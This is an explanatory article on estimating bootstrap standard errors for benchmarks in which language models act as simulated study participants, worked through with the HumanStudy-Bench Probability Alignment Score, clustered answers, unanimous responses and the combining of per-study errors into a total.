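# Bootstrap standard errors for language model evaluations with simulated participants

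## Simulated participants, benchmark scores and sources of error

A simulated participant is a language model instance that answers a study's tasks as if it were one human participant. Researchers run hundreds or thousands of these instances through the materials of a published experiment, apply the original statistical tests to the answers, and score how well the results agree with those from human participants. The score is subject to chance because a language model picks its words partly at random and can give different answers to the same question. A standard error measures how much the score would vary over repetitions. The bootstrap estimates it without new calls to the model, by repeatedly resampling the existing simulated participants and recomputing the score each time. Whether this is the standard error a reader needs depends on what else could change if someone ran the whole evaluation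 again.

The practice is only a few years old. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) proposed "Turing Experiments", in which a model simulates a sample of people instead of one individual. They created different participants by changing the title and surname in the prompt, so that "Ms. Olson" judged a sentence in one record and somebody else did in the next. With the largest model, they reproduced known human findings on bargaining, sentence reading and obedience. Their fourth experiment, on the wisdom of crowds, went wrong with some newer models because most simulated participants gave the exactly correct answer to obscure questions such as the melting point of aluminium. In the same year, Argyle and colleagues gave the practice its other common name, silicon sampling. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) recounts that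 they prompted GPT-3, an early language model, with demographic backstories and reproduced opinion distributions from a large American election survey.

Silicon samples have since spread through psychology, economics, sociology and marketing, according to *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025). *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) cites evidence that models can predict the average effects of experiments, but also evidence that personas (descriptions of who the model should be) explain little of how individuals differ. Simulated answers also tend to vary less than human ones, which *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* calls variance collapse. This affects any error computed from the simulated data alone. If every simulated participant answers "660 degrees", resampling them changes nothing and the bootstrap error is zero, no matter how much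 the data differ from a human sample.

### HumanStudy-Bench

Early evaluations each used their own tasks and metrics, and Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026) argued in *SimBench* that the results could not be compared. Their benchmark is one attempt at a standard test. HumanStudy-Bench is another, and it is the running example here because its makers published both the scores and their bootstrap standard errors. To build it, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, chose 12 human studies published between 1946 and 2003 from about 100 candidates. They turned each study into a program that presents the tasks as text and analyses the answers. The benchmark scores 45 hypotheses, each with some support from later human research.

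| Study | Task | Scored hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| False consensus | Choose an action in a dilemma, estimate how many peers would choose the same | 5 |
| Anchoring | Say whether a quantity is above or below a given number, then estimate it | 4 |
| Framing | Choose between options worded as gains or as losses | 4 |
| Representativeness | Judge how likely various samples are, such as birth orders | 6 |
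| Beauty contest | Guess a number near a set multiple of the average guess, over four rounds | 6 |
| Prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb | Cooperate or compete, with the opponent's move known or unknown | 1 |
| Bargaining | Offer a partner a share of $5 or $10 | 2 |
| Trust game | Send part of $10 to a partner, who gets triple and may return some | 4 |
| Intentional action | Judge whether a foreseen side effect was intentional | 4 |
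| Impression formation | Read a list of traits and describe the person | 5 |
| Minimal groups | Divide points between groups formed by a coin toss | 1 |
| Pluralistic ignorance | Rate one's own comfort with campus drinking and that of other students | 3 |

An agent configuration is a model paired with an agent design, which is a set of instructions for simulating a participant. The benchmark has ten models and four agent designs. *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026), a companion account of the benchmark, prints the prompts. The blank design (A1) only asks the model to follow the experimenter's instructions and be concise. Role-play (A2) adds a line telling the model that it is a human taking part in a psychology experiment. The demographic design (A3) adds an age, a gender and an education, for instance a 21-year-old female college student. The backstory design (A4) adds a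 paragraph of invented life history, such as that of a landscape architect who gardens at weekends and plays golf with his brother on Sundays.

Ten models and four designs make forty configurations. Each configuration generates the same 6,588 simulated participants across the 12 studies. The temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, is set to 1.0. A full pass costs between $0.20 and $10.37, depending on the configuration.

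Each condition of each study has as many simulated participants as the original had human ones. For example, the main false-consensus questionnaire has 320, and one of the intentional-action experiments has 42. Because a simulation could use any number of participants, giving larger samples more weight would let anyone shift the benchmark score by simulating more participants. Liu and colleagues give this as a reason for counting all studies equally in the total.

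### The Probability Alignment Score

HumanStudy-Bench's main score, the Probability Alignment Score (PAS), runs from 0 to 1 and measures whether the human and simulated data support the same conclusion about an effect. A companion score for the size of effects is not used below. To calculate PAS, the benchmark first runs one statistical test on the simulated answers, in the same form that the original researchers used on the human answers.

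The test statistic first becomes a Bayes factor, the probability of the data if there is an effect divided by their probability if there is none. To compute the numerator one has to say how large effects tend to be, and for most tests Liu and colleagues use a standard heavy-tailed distribution centred on zero. For tables of counts they use an approximation that a pocket calculator can handle:

BF ≈ exp((χ² − df · ln n) / 2)

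Here χ² is the test statistic, df is its degrees of freedom, and n is the number of people. The intentional-action experiment with 42 people had χ² = 9.5 with one degree of freedom, which gives a Bayes factor of about 18.

Next the Bayes factor becomes a probability that the effect exists, BF / (1 + BF), on the assumption that effect and no effect were equally likely beforehand. A Bayes factor of 18 turns into 0.95. Call this probability h for the human data and a for the simulated data. The score of the test is then the probability that both are in the same state:

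PAS = h · a + (1 − h) · (1 − a)

The first product is the probability that both have the effect, and the second is the probability that neither does. Weak human evidence pulls the score toward 0.5. When h = 0.95, a simulation that shows the effect with certainty scores only 0.95, and when h = 0.5, every simulation scores 0.5.

Multiplying the two probabilities is valid only if the human and simulated evidence are independent. They may not be, because these experiments are famous and the models' training data very likely included descriptions of them. Liu and colleagues checked whether models that recognise a study also score better on it. DeepSeek V3.2 identified the trust game in 95% of runs and scored 0.293 on it, while GPT OSS 120b identified the intentional-action study in 5% of runs and scored 0.997. Two models and two studies are limited evidence, but recognising an experiment evidently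 does not guarantee agreement with its participants.

The false-consensus effect provides a worked example. People who would do something, such as walk around campus wearing an advertising board, give higher estimates of how many of their peers would do it than people who would refuse. In the human questionnaire the test statistic was F = 49.1, where F compares the difference between groups with the scatter inside them and chance alone produces a value near 1. The Bayes factor is therefore enormous, and h is effectively 1. In Liu and colleagues' example, the simulated participants gave F = 1.2, so the effect was nearly absent. The paper reports a as about 0.13 and the agreement as about 0.20, but these figures are inconsistent because with h = 1 the formula reduces to PAS = a. Recomputing from F = 1.2 with the benchmark's usual prior, and assuming that the 320 participants split evenly between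 the two choices, gives a Bayes factor of about 0.22 and a = 0.18. The agreement is therefore roughly 0.2, and the 0.13 appears to be an error.

The two-state formula has an obvious hole. Suppose the simulated participants showed a strong effect in the wrong direction. Then h and a would both be near 1, and the score would be excellent. For hypotheses with a direction, Liu and colleagues therefore split "effect" into positive and negative and add up three products:

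PAS = h₊ · a₊ + h₋ · a₋ + h₀ · a₀

The score is now near zero when there is strong evidence for effects in opposite directions. In the false-consensus example, the simulated probability of 0.18 is split between the two directions according to how clearly the simulated data favor one of them. About 0.15 of it counts as agreement if the data favor the same direction as the human result, and about 0.02 if they favor the opposite direction.

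PAS also depends on the number of simulated participants. If the same weak simulated effect stays the same size but the sample grows from 320 to 3,200, F rises to about 12, the Bayes factor to about 15, and the two-state agreement from 0.18 to 0.94, even though the simulated behaviour has not changed. A larger simulated sample can therefore change the quantity being estimated, whereas for an average it would only make the estimate more precise. This is a second reason to copy the original sample sizes.

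Scores on individual tests tend to be near 0 or 1. Liu and colleagues found that 25% were above 0.9 and 31% were below 0.1. Slightly stronger or weaker simulated evidence barely changes a score near 0 or 1 but changes a score near the middle a lot, so the minority of tests with scores near the middle should produce much of the variation in a study's score.

The benchmark averages the tests of each hypothesis into a hypothesis score, the hypothesis scores of each study into a study score, and the 12 study scores into a total score. Because studies count equally, the single minimal-groups hypothesis has a weight of 1/12 in the total score, while each of the five false-consensus hypotheses has a weight of 1/60.

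### Standard deviation and standard error

The standard deviation describes how far individual data points lie from their mean, while the standard error describes how much the mean would vary from one sample to another. *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean* (Habibzadeh, 2025) makes the same distinction between the spread of the data and the precision of the mean. *Common statistical errors in systematic reviews* lists confusing the two among the most frequent data-entry errors in its field. The tutorial's example has six values, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4 and 5, with a mean of 3.3 and a standard deviation of 1.2. For a simple mean of independent values, the standard error equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the sample size, here 1.2 / √6, or about 0.5. With 600 values of the same kind, the standard deviation would stay near 1.2 and the standard error would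 fall to about 0.05.

No such shortcut exists for PAS, because a study score has passed through Bayes factors and several layers of averaging. Hence the bootstrap.

The standard error formula assumes that a repetition means drawing new values from the same source under the same conditions. A different kind of repetition requires a different standard error, so the same score can have several correct ones. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) makes this point for ordinary question-and-answer benchmarks. If the model answers the same questions again, the score varies because of what the paper calls prediction noise. If the evaluators also draw a new set of questions, this adds data noise, and the total variance is the sum of the two variances. Anyone who cares only about the original questions can ignore the data noise.

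Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, classifies each ingredient of an evaluation as random or fixed. Test items and prompt wordings are random because the ones used stand for many others that could have been used. The model and the temperature are fixed because the evaluator chose them deliberately and wants to know about them specifically. The ingredient that matters most differs between evaluations. In a safety benchmark where other language models judged the answers, the choice of judge contributed 43.8% of the variance and prompt wording under 0.5%. In a multiple-choice knowledge test without judges, the questions contributed about 80%. Neither figure carries over to simulated participants, so a source of variation that was negligible in one of these evaluations can't be assumed negligible for them.

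For a benchmark like HumanStudy-Bench, at least five things could happen again and come out differently:

- The drawing of simulated participants. The same configuration in the same run could have produced another 320 respondents, with other random word choices and, under the demographic and backstory designs, other ages and life histories.
- The whole run. Someone could generate all participants afresh next month. Liu and colleagues warn that answers can change with model updates and changes on the provider's side, and such a change can shift every participant in a run together. It happened to them in a crude form: the provider retired Grok 4.1 Fast before the benchmark was complete, and Grok 4.3 had to play the trust game under the backstory design.
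- The wording of the prompts. "You are participating" could have been "Imagine you are a person" or "You have been recruited", with the same information after it. Other settings belong here too, such as the temperature or the separate model that converts free-text answers into numbers.
- The choice of studies. Another 12 out of the 100 candidates would have given another total.
- The human sample. Another 320 students would not have produced F = 49.1 again. Liu and colleagues simulated human replications of every scored test at the original sample sizes, taking the published results as the truth, and the average PAS was 0.848. A perfect imitation of the human population should therefore expect about 0.85 and not 1. The best of the forty configurations reached 0.589.

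A participant-level bootstrap covers only the drawing of simulated participants, and it holds the run, the prompts, the studies and the human results fixed.

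## Resampling participants to estimate a study's standard error

The most direct way to find the standard error of a study's score is to simulate the study hundreds of times and measure the spread of the scores. The bootstrap needs only the simulated participants from a single run. Efron (1979), in *Bootstrap Methods*, proposed treating the observed sample as if it were the whole population. A computer draws new samples from its n members, picking each member with probability 1/n on every draw. The spread of the score across these new samples estimates its spread across repeated runs of the study.

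Efron compared this with an older method, the jackknife, which recomputes a statistic once for each observation, leaving that observation out. As the sample grows, the bootstrap's estimate of the median's variance converges to the correct value if the data come from a continuous distribution, but the jackknife's does not. The bootstrap also needs no formula for the statistic.

### The algorithm

For one study and one agent configuration, a participant-level bootstrap has four steps:

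1. In each condition, draw N participants at random, with replacement, from the N simulated participants in that condition. Each one comes with all its answers.
2. Run the study's statistical tests on the redrawn data, compare them with the unchanged human evidence, and average the results into a study score.
3. Repeat the first two steps B times, which gives scores s₁ to s_B with mean s̄.
4. Take the standard deviation of these scores as the standard error:

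SE = √( Σ (s_b − s̄)² / (B − 1) )

Drawing with replacement means one participant can appear three times in a redraw and another not at all. On average, about 25 of the 39 participants appear at least once. Without replacement, every redraw would contain the same 39 people, so every score would be the same.

Efron's version for two samples draws from each sample separately. This suits experiments in which the researchers fixed the number of people per condition. In other studies, the groups depend on participants' answers. For the main false-consensus questionnaire, researchers gave each of four stories to 80 people and compared those who chose one action with those who chose the other. A bootstrap should draw 80 participants within each story and let the number who choose each action vary, as it would in a fresh sample. The minimal-groups study splits participants at the median of how strongly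 they identify with their group, so the bootstrap must recompute the median for each resample.

The algorithm assumes that the participants are independent draws from one source. Separate model calls with randomly drawn profiles fit this assumption. A fixed list of backstories fits it less well. If every rerun would use the same 39 life histories, resampling them adds variation that the reruns would not show, so the standard error is too large for those reruns. The standard error is too small when a shared run effect shifts all participants together, because resampling captures only the differences between participants.

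### From a difference in percentages to a PAS

The data from the larger intentional-action experiment are simple enough to check the bootstrap by hand. Half of the 78 participants read about a company chairman who knowingly harmed the environment, and 82% of them called the harm intentional. The other 39 read about a chairman who knowingly helped the environment, and 23% of them called the help intentional. Suppose a configuration reproduced these answers exactly, with 32 of 39 simulated participants saying yes in the harm condition and 9 of 39 in the help condition. The difference between the two proportions would be 0.59.

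For yes-or-no data, Efron worked out the bootstrap variance without any simulation. If a share x of n people say yes, it is x(1 − x)/n, the usual textbook formula. The two conditions are independent, so their variances add:

SE = √(0.82 × 0.18 / 39 + 0.23 × 0.77 / 39) ≈ 0.091

Infinitely many redraws would give exactly this number, but a finite number of them gives only an approximation. One redraw might contain 34 and 8 yes answers, a difference of 0.67, and the next 30 and 11, a difference of 0.49. If the redrawn differences follow a bell curve, the standard deviation of B of them has a relative random error of about 1/√(2B), which is 5% at the default of B = 200 used by Liu and colleagues.

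| Redraws (B) | Random error of the SE | Where the SE falls about two times in three |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | 0.082 to 0.100 |
| 200 | 5% | 0.087 to 0.096 |
| 1,000 | 2.2% | 0.089 to 0.093 |
| 5,000 | 1% | 0.090 to 0.092 |

More redraws require no calls to the language model, so there is little reason to limit their number. But they do not remove the error that comes from having only 39 participants per condition. A different set of 78 simulated participants would have given slightly different percentages, and the formula's result would typically have changed by about 8%. With small samples, this error can be much larger than the error from using too few redraws. In one of Efron's simulations, with samples of 13 observations, the bootstrap estimated a scaled error of the median whose true value was 0.95. Over 200 samples, its estimates averaged 1.00 with a standard deviation of 0.32.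 Efron calculated that using infinitely many redraws per sample instead of 100 would have lowered that standard deviation only to 0.31.

The PAS barely changes across redraws, even when the difference between conditions varies by almost 0.2. With 32 and 9 yes answers, χ² is 27.2, the Bayes factor is about 90,000, and the probability of an effect is 0.99999. The human evidence is equally strong, so the PAS is practically 1. It is also 1.000 for a redraw with 34 and 8 yes answers, and 0.999 for one with 30 and 11.

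The binomial probabilities give this PAS a standard error of about 0.016, but 200 redraws estimate it poorly. Nearly two thirds of the variance comes from redraws in which the gap shrinks from 23 people to 11 or fewer, which happens about once in 800 redraws. Four out of five sets of 200 redraws contain none of these, and their standard error is typically 0.01 or below. A set that contains one gives 0.02 or more. The 5% rule assumes a bell curve, but these scores pile up against 1 with a thin tail below, so B = 200 is too low for such a score.

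The smaller intentional-action experiment, about a lieutenant and his soldiers, had only 21 people per condition. A simulated sample with 16 and 6 yes answers matches its χ² of 9.5 and gets a PAS of 0.90. Compared with the chairman experiment, the standard error of the difference is about 1.5 times as large, at 0.14, and the standard error of the PAS is more than ten times as large, at about 0.19. The PAS is so much noisier because the redraws cross the steep middle part of its scale. The redraws also have an average PAS of only about 0.82, well below the original 0.90. Redrawing adds noise to an already noisy sample, and the extra noise shifts the mean because the scale is curved. The bootstrap standard error doesn't include this shift, because it measures scatter around the shifted mean.

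PAS's dependence on evidence is also why a redraw must have exactly N participants. The standard error of an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so anyone who redrew 10 participants instead of 39 could rescale the result. This rescaling would not work for PAS, because the smaller redraws would describe the score of a smaller study. With 10 participants per condition and the same percentages as in the chairman experiment, χ² falls to 7.0, the Bayes factor to about 7 and the probability of an effect to 0.88.

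### What to redraw when answers depend on one another

Many studies take several answers from each participant. A simulated participant whose backstory makes it cautious may lean the same way on every question, so its second answer adds less information than an answer from another participant. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures this dependence as the share of the variance in answers that lies between participants, which equals the correlation between two answers from the same participant.

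Suppose each participant gives m answers, each with variance σ². The variance of one participant's average contains m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each of size ICC · σ²:

Var = (1/m²) · [mσ² + m(m − 1) · ICC · σ²] = (σ²/m) · [1 + (m − 1) · ICC]

If the answers were independent, the variance would be σ²/m. The factor in brackets, 1 + (m − 1) · ICC, is called the design effect. Averaging over N independent participants divides both variances by N, so the design effect stays the same.

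With four answers per participant and an ICC of 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.6 = 2.8. Its square root is 1.67, so an analyst who treats the answers as independent gets a standard error that is too small by a factor of 1.67. For example, if 39 participants each answer four questions and 80% of the answers are yes, the naive formula gives a standard error of 0.032, but the correct value is 0.054. The 156 answers are worth about as much as 56 independent ones. A response-level bootstrap also underestimates the standard error, because it redraws answers individually instead of keeping each participant's answers together. This problem is relevant to HumanStudy-Bench, whose reported errors come from redrawing responses, according to its latest account.

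The ICC depends on how the simulation works. Under the blank design, every participant has the same prompt. If the program also sends each question in a separate call, without the earlier answers, only a label in the data file connects one participant's answers. The ICC is then zero, and both bootstraps give the same standard error on average. Backstories, or a single conversation that runs through all the questions, can raise the ICC. Even a small ICC can produce a large design effect when each participant gives many answers. In the anchoring study, each participant estimates 15 quantities, so an ICC of 0.1 gives a design effect of 2.4.

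Treating responses as independent can also make the standard error too large when a study compares responses from the same person. The pluralistic-ignorance study, for example, subtracts each student's own comfort rating from the rating that the same student gives the average student. The variance of this difference is 2σ²(1 − ICC), because a student's general tendency to give high ratings drops out in the subtraction. With an ICC of 0.6, treating the two ratings as if they came from different people makes the standard error 1.58 times too large. Response-level standard errors are therefore not always too small. A study that mixes averages with within-person contrasts can have both kinds of error, and they need not cancel.

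Redrawing whole participants handles both cases without requiring an estimate of the ICC. *Bootstrapping clustered data* (Field and Welsh, 2007) provides theoretical support by comparing ways of resampling clustered data under two models. One model adds a random shift for each cluster to independent noise for each observation, much as a participant's caution might shift all of their answers. Redrawing whole clusters gave consistent variance estimates under both models, meaning that the estimates approach the right value as the data grow. Resampling residuals, the deviations left after fitting a model, gave consistent estimates under only one.

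Redrawing the answers within each participant, after redrawing the participants, makes the standard error too large. A participant's average already contains the noise of its m answers, so the observed spread between participants includes that noise, and a second round of drawing counts most of it again. Engineers at the job-search company Indeed tested this in 2026 with simulated model runs, where the clusters were 200 questions with five runs each. Redrawing within the clusters as well made the intervals 31% wider, which is the expected increase. With their ICC of 0.025, the correct variance is proportional to (1 + 4 × 0.025)/5 = 0.22, the second round adds another 0.156, and the square root of 0.376/0.22 is 1.31. With four answers and an ICC of 0.6, the same mistake would widen the intervals by only about 5%.

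Participants who interact are not independent. In the trust game, a receiver can only return money that a sender has sent, so the two form a cluster and the bootstrap should resample whole pairs. The original experiment had 32 pairs who played without any information about others and 28 pairs who first read a report on how the earlier 32 had fared. Liu and colleagues kept this structure. Redrawing the 28 pairs holds the report fixed, but if the first 32 pairs had sent less money, the report would have been different and the later pairs might have acted differently. The bootstrap cannot capture this effect because it only reuses recorded answers, and no one asked the later pairs what they would have done after reading a different report.

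The problem is worse in the beauty contest, where players get feedback after each round. If the feedback is the average guess of their own simulated group, every guess from the second round on depends on everyone else's first guess. The independent unit is then the whole group, and an evaluation may have only a handful of groups. The bootstrap works poorly with so few units. With three groups there are only ten distinct redraws, and the standard error of a mean is about 18% too small, because the bootstrap divides by the number of units where the unbiased variance formula divides by one less. (With 39 units the shortfall is about 1%.) Cameron et al. (2007) note in *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors* that even standard tests that allow for clusters can reject true hypotheses too often when there are only 5 to 30 clusters. An evaluator who wants a trustworthy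 standard error for a group game probably has to simulate more groups.

### Where the bootstrap fails

If all 39 simulated participants in a condition say yes, the standard error is zero, as in the example of the melting point of aluminium. Such unanimity is common with language models. In the intentional-action task, Liu and colleagues found that the median configuration called the harmful side effect intentional 95.7% of the time and the helpful one 0% of the time. The human figures were 82% and 23%. If 37 of 39 simulated participants say yes in the harmful condition and none of 39 do in the helpful one, the bootstrap standard error of the difference is 0.035, all of it due to the two who said no in the harmful condition.

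A model that gives the same answer for all 39 participants may still sometimes give the other answer. If it does so at a true rate r, the probability of never seeing that answer is (1 − r)³⁹. This probability is 5% when r is 7.4%, so we cannot exclude rates up to roughly that level. The approximation 3/N gives 7.7%. At a true rate of 5%, roughly one run in seven would be unanimous and have an estimated standard error of zero.

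How much a bootstrap standard error of zero understates the uncertainty depends on the score. If all 39 participants say yes in one condition and none do in the other, the PAS is at its ceiling, and a few dissenters in another run would not move it, so zero is close enough to the truth. If everyone says yes in both conditions, the χ² test is undefined, and a program that treats this as no effect gives a PAS of about 0.05, since human evidence points strongly to an effect. The bootstrap standard error is again zero, but the score could be several times larger in the next run. For example, if the true rate of dissent is 8% in the condition about the helpful chairman, three people there would typically say no, χ² would be 3.1, and the score would be about 0.34.

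Efron allowed for resampling from something other than the raw sample. One of his variants adds random noise to each redrawn value, but he scaled the noise by the sample's standard deviation, so it adds nothing when all the answers are identical. For yes-or-no answers, an evaluator could add one imaginary answer of each kind and draw from the resulting rate, 40 out of 41 instead of 39 out of 39. That gives the proportion a standard error of 0.025. This figure depends as much on the imaginary answers as on the data, but it is less misleading than zero. Reporting the upper limit of 8% next to the score would work equally well.

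A small cell can cause trouble even when its participants disagree, because a redraw may make it unanimous. In one of the impression-formation experiments, 20 participants read that a person was polite and 26 read that he was blunt. If 19 of the 20 give the same answer, 36% of redraws leave out the other participant and make the cell unanimous. Any test that divides by the variation within groups can then produce enormous values, or no value if both groups are unanimous. Groups that participants form by their own choices can disappear from a redraw. If only 3 of 80 respondents refuse to carry the advertising board, about 5% of redraws contain no refusers, so the test has no second group to compare. A program that silently skips these redraws computes the spread of the score over only the redraws where the test worked, which is a different quantity. The number of skipped redraws belongs in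 the report of the result.

Scores that jump at a threshold can have larger bootstrap standard errors than smooth ones. A simple alternative to PAS gives 1 point if the human and simulated results are both significant at the 5% level and 0 if only one is. In the lieutenant experiment, with 16 and 6 yes answers, about 11% of redraws lose significance, so the standard error of this all-or-nothing score is √(0.89 × 0.11), or 0.31, against 0.19 for PAS. In the chairman experiment, practically no redraw loses significance, so the score's standard error is almost zero. Liu and colleagues argue more generally for PAS that, right at the threshold, an all-or-nothing decision has a variance of 0.25, while their smooth version has 0.0625 times the variance of the log Bayes factor. The smooth version therefore varies less as long as the log Bayes factor's variance is below 4.

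PAS does not remove jumps that arise earlier, when a study turns answers into data. One representativeness task asks for an estimate of how many families have a certain birth order, and the evaluator counts how many answers fall below the correct value of 72. If all fifty participants answer 71 instead of 72, their answers differ only slightly, but the count rises from 0 to 50, and the bootstrap standard error is zero in both cases. Medians have a related problem. Efron's proof that the bootstrap works for them assumes a continuous distribution, and language models often give round numbers. If 60% of simulated participants give the same round estimate, hardly any redraw moves the median. If the answers split evenly between two round numbers, the median jumps between them from one redraw to another, and its standard error mostly reflects the gap between the two numbers.

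## Combining study errors into the error of a total score

The bootstrap gives each study score its own standard error, but leaderboards rank configurations by their totals. The total is the plain average of the K study scores:

T = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_K) / K

If the random errors of the studies are independent, the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances. Dividing the sum by K divides its variance by K². The standard error of the total is therefore

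SE(T) = (1/K) · √(SE₁² + SE₂² + … + SE_K²)

Liu and colleagues use this formula for HumanStudy-Bench, on the assumption that the study scores are approximately independent.

Suppose each of the 12 studies has a standard error of 0.04. The squares add up to 0.0192, the square root is 0.139, and dividing by 12 gives a standard error of 0.0115 for the total score. Because the errors are equal, this is the same as 0.04/√12. The total is more precise than any single study because the errors partly cancel.

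Real studies are unlikely to have equal standard errors. For the two intentional-action experiments above, the standard errors of the PAS were about 0.016 and 0.19. Suppose eleven studies have a standard error of 0.01 and the twelfth has 0.12. The total's standard error is then 0.0104, close to the previous result, but 93% of the variance comes from the twelfth study. Halving the errors of the eleven precise studies would lower the total's error only to 0.0101, while halving the error of the noisy one would lower it to 0.0057. Additional model calls are therefore best used on the noisy study. Adding participants to it would change the PAS itself, but averaging the scores of four independent simulations at the original sample size would halve that study's standard error.

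If the studies have unequal weights w_k that add up to 1, the formula becomes

SE(T) = √(w₁² · SE₁² + … + w_K² · SE_K²)

For example, someone might weight HumanStudy-Bench's studies by their number of hypotheses, so that false consensus counts for 5/45 of the total and minimal groups for 1/45. If every study had an error of 0.04, the total's error would rise from 0.0115 with equal weights to 0.0126, because errors cancel less when some studies count more than others.

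The weights that minimise the error are proportional to 1/SE_k², the usual choice in meta-analysis. In the uneven example they would lower the total's error from 0.0104 to 0.0030, but the noisy study would have less than 0.1% of the weight. Liu and colleagues object that meta-analysis assumes all the studies estimate the same quantity, whereas the studies in a benchmark are distinct tasks. Another problem is that the bootstrap estimates an error of zero for a study in which all simulated participants give the same answer, so that study would get all the weight, however badly the configuration did on it.

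### Errors that move together

Without independence, the variance of the total also includes the covariance of every pair of studies. If ρ_jk is the correlation between the errors of studies j and k, then

Var(T) = (1/K²) · [Σ SE_k² + 2 · Σ ρ_jk · SE_j · SE_k]

where the second sum runs over all pairs. With equal errors and one common correlation ρ, this simplifies to

SE(T) = (SE/√K) · √(1 + (K − 1) · ρ)

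The term under the second root is the design effect again, with studies in place of a participant's answers. For 12 studies with errors of 0.04 and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 11 × 0.2 = 3.2, so the correlation raises the total's standard error from 0.0115 to 0.0207. Adding studies would not help much, because even with infinitely many the error would be 0.04 × √0.2, or 0.018. In the uneven example, the same correlation raises the error only from 0.0104 to 0.0126, since one study contributes most of the variance.

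Reusing personas can correlate the errors of different studies. If the same personas play the trust game, choose between gambles and divide points between groups, a sample with many cautious personas can shift all three scores. The bootstrap can capture this if, whenever it draws a persona, it uses that persona's answers in every study. *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution* (2026) describes a similar procedure for a benchmark in which each item appears in 27 combinations of languages. The procedure redraws items together with all their variants and then recomputes every aggregate score. Persona reuse probably matters less in HumanStudy-Bench's demographic design, because it samples profiles from each study's own reported participants.

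A shared run effect, such as a model update that makes all simulated participants more generous, could also correlate the studies' errors, and the bootstrap would miss this correlation. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* describes a similar problem with ordinary benchmarks. Adding up the variances of single questions gives the correct variance of the total score when the randomness acts on each question separately, as it does when a model samples its words. This method fails for the training seed, because retraining a model with another seed changes its answers to many questions at once.

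The correlations can also be negative. If an update makes the model more cautious, the simulated participants may become more like the human participants in one study and less like them in another. These changes would partly cancel in the total, and the independence formula would overstate the error.

A model's constant bias causes no correlation of this kind. If a model always offers its partner too much money, its scores may be low in both the bargaining study and the trust game, but they will be low in every run. The bias is therefore part of the expected scores, and covariance measures only how deviations from those scores vary together. For the same reason, one can't estimate ρ by checking whether configurations that do well in one study also do well in another, because ρ is the correlation across repeated runs of a single configuration.

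Errors within a study are usually correlated because several hypotheses often use the same participants. In the main false-consensus questionnaire, the people who estimated their peers' choices also rated the traits of those who would make each choice. If a redraw contains few people who refused the request, both tests have less evidence.

Suppose two hypothesis scores each have a standard error of 0.10 and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The standard error of their average is 0.087, but the formula that assumes independence gives 0.071. The bootstrap avoids this mistake by recomputing all hypothesis scores from the same redraw, averaging them into one study score, and then taking the standard deviation of the study score over the redraws. This accounts for positive and negative correlations without estimating any of them.

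### Totals that are not plain averages

HumanStudy-Bench now uses plain averages at every level. In the companion account, Liu and colleagues instead converted each score A within a study into arctanh(2A − 1), averaged these values and converted the average back. This is equivalent to averaging log-odds, because arctanh(2A − 1) is half of ln(A / (1 − A)).

On that scale, tiny differences near 0 or 1 become large. In the chairman experiment, the PAS was about 0.99998 for the original simulated sample and 0.9992 for a redraw with 30 and 11 yes answers. Suppose the same hypothesis has a second test with a score of 0.2. The plain average of the two tests is 0.600 in both cases, but the transformed average is 0.991 for the original sample and 0.945 for the redraw. A score of exactly 0 or 1 would become infinite. In their later account, Liu and colleagues defend plain averages, arguing that extreme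 scores don't dominate them and that they require no artificial limit on the scores.

When a score depends on others through a smooth curve, the delta method gives an approximate standard error. It multiplies each component's error by the slope of the combined score with respect to that component, and then squares, adds and takes the root as before. For the arctanh rule with M tests and a combined score G, the slope for a test with score A is

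G · (1 − G) / (M · A · (1 − A))

If two independent tests score 0.5 and 0.9, each with a standard error of 0.05, their transformed average is 0.75. The slopes of this average with respect to the two scores are 0.375 and 1.04, so its standard error is 0.055. The plain average is 0.70, with a standard error of 0.035.

The delta method works only if the function's slope stays nearly constant within the range of likely errors. This condition fails for a score of 0.99 with a standard error of 0.05, and PAS values are often close to 0 or 1. A full redraw avoids the problem by repeating the whole calculation, from the participants' answers to the study score. Both accounts of HumanStudy-Bench take a plain average of the finished study scores, so the propagation formula remains valid for that last step.

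The benchmark's companion score for effect sizes is a concordance coefficient, which has no such last step. It pools the effects from all studies and measures how closely the simulated effects match the human ones in size. If one simulated effect grows, the overall mean and spread change, and so does the contribution of every other study. To get a standard error, an evaluator has to redraw the participants in all 12 studies, recompute every effect and calculate one coefficient per redraw.

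Medians and geometric means also lack a simple formula for their standard error, according to Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025) in *From tests to effect sizes*. They compared four language models on a question-answering test in 12 languages and simulated 1,000 replications. The choice of average affected the order of the two middle-ranked models more than random error did. One ranked above the other in 75.5% of replications when the total was an arithmetic mean, but in only 5.1% when it was a geometric mean.

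### The studies as the target or as a sample

So far, a repetition has meant new simulated participants in the same 12 studies. The propagation formula assumes that the score is meant to describe only those studies. If they represent a wider class, such as classic experiments in social science, a repetition would also involve other studies, and the score would vary more.

One can write each study score as

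S_k = μ + d_k + e_k

where μ is the average score over the wider class, d_k is the amount by which study k is easier or harder than average for this configuration, and e_k is the random error from the simulated participants. When the 12 studies are the target, the d_k are fixed parts of the answer and only the e_k count as error. When μ is the target, both count:

Var(T) = τ²/K + (1/K²) · Σ SE_k²

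Here τ is the standard deviation of the d_k. It does not need to be estimated separately, because the observed spread of the study scores already includes both this variation and the participants' noise. If the 12 study scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard error is 0.25/√12, or 0.072, which is more than six times the 0.0115 from the propagation formula. Adding the 0.0115 would count the participants' noise twice.

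With study errors of 0.04, the simulated participants contribute only about 2.6% of this variance. Removing their noise would lower the standard error from 0.072 to 0.071. Lowering it to 0.0115 would take about 470 studies.

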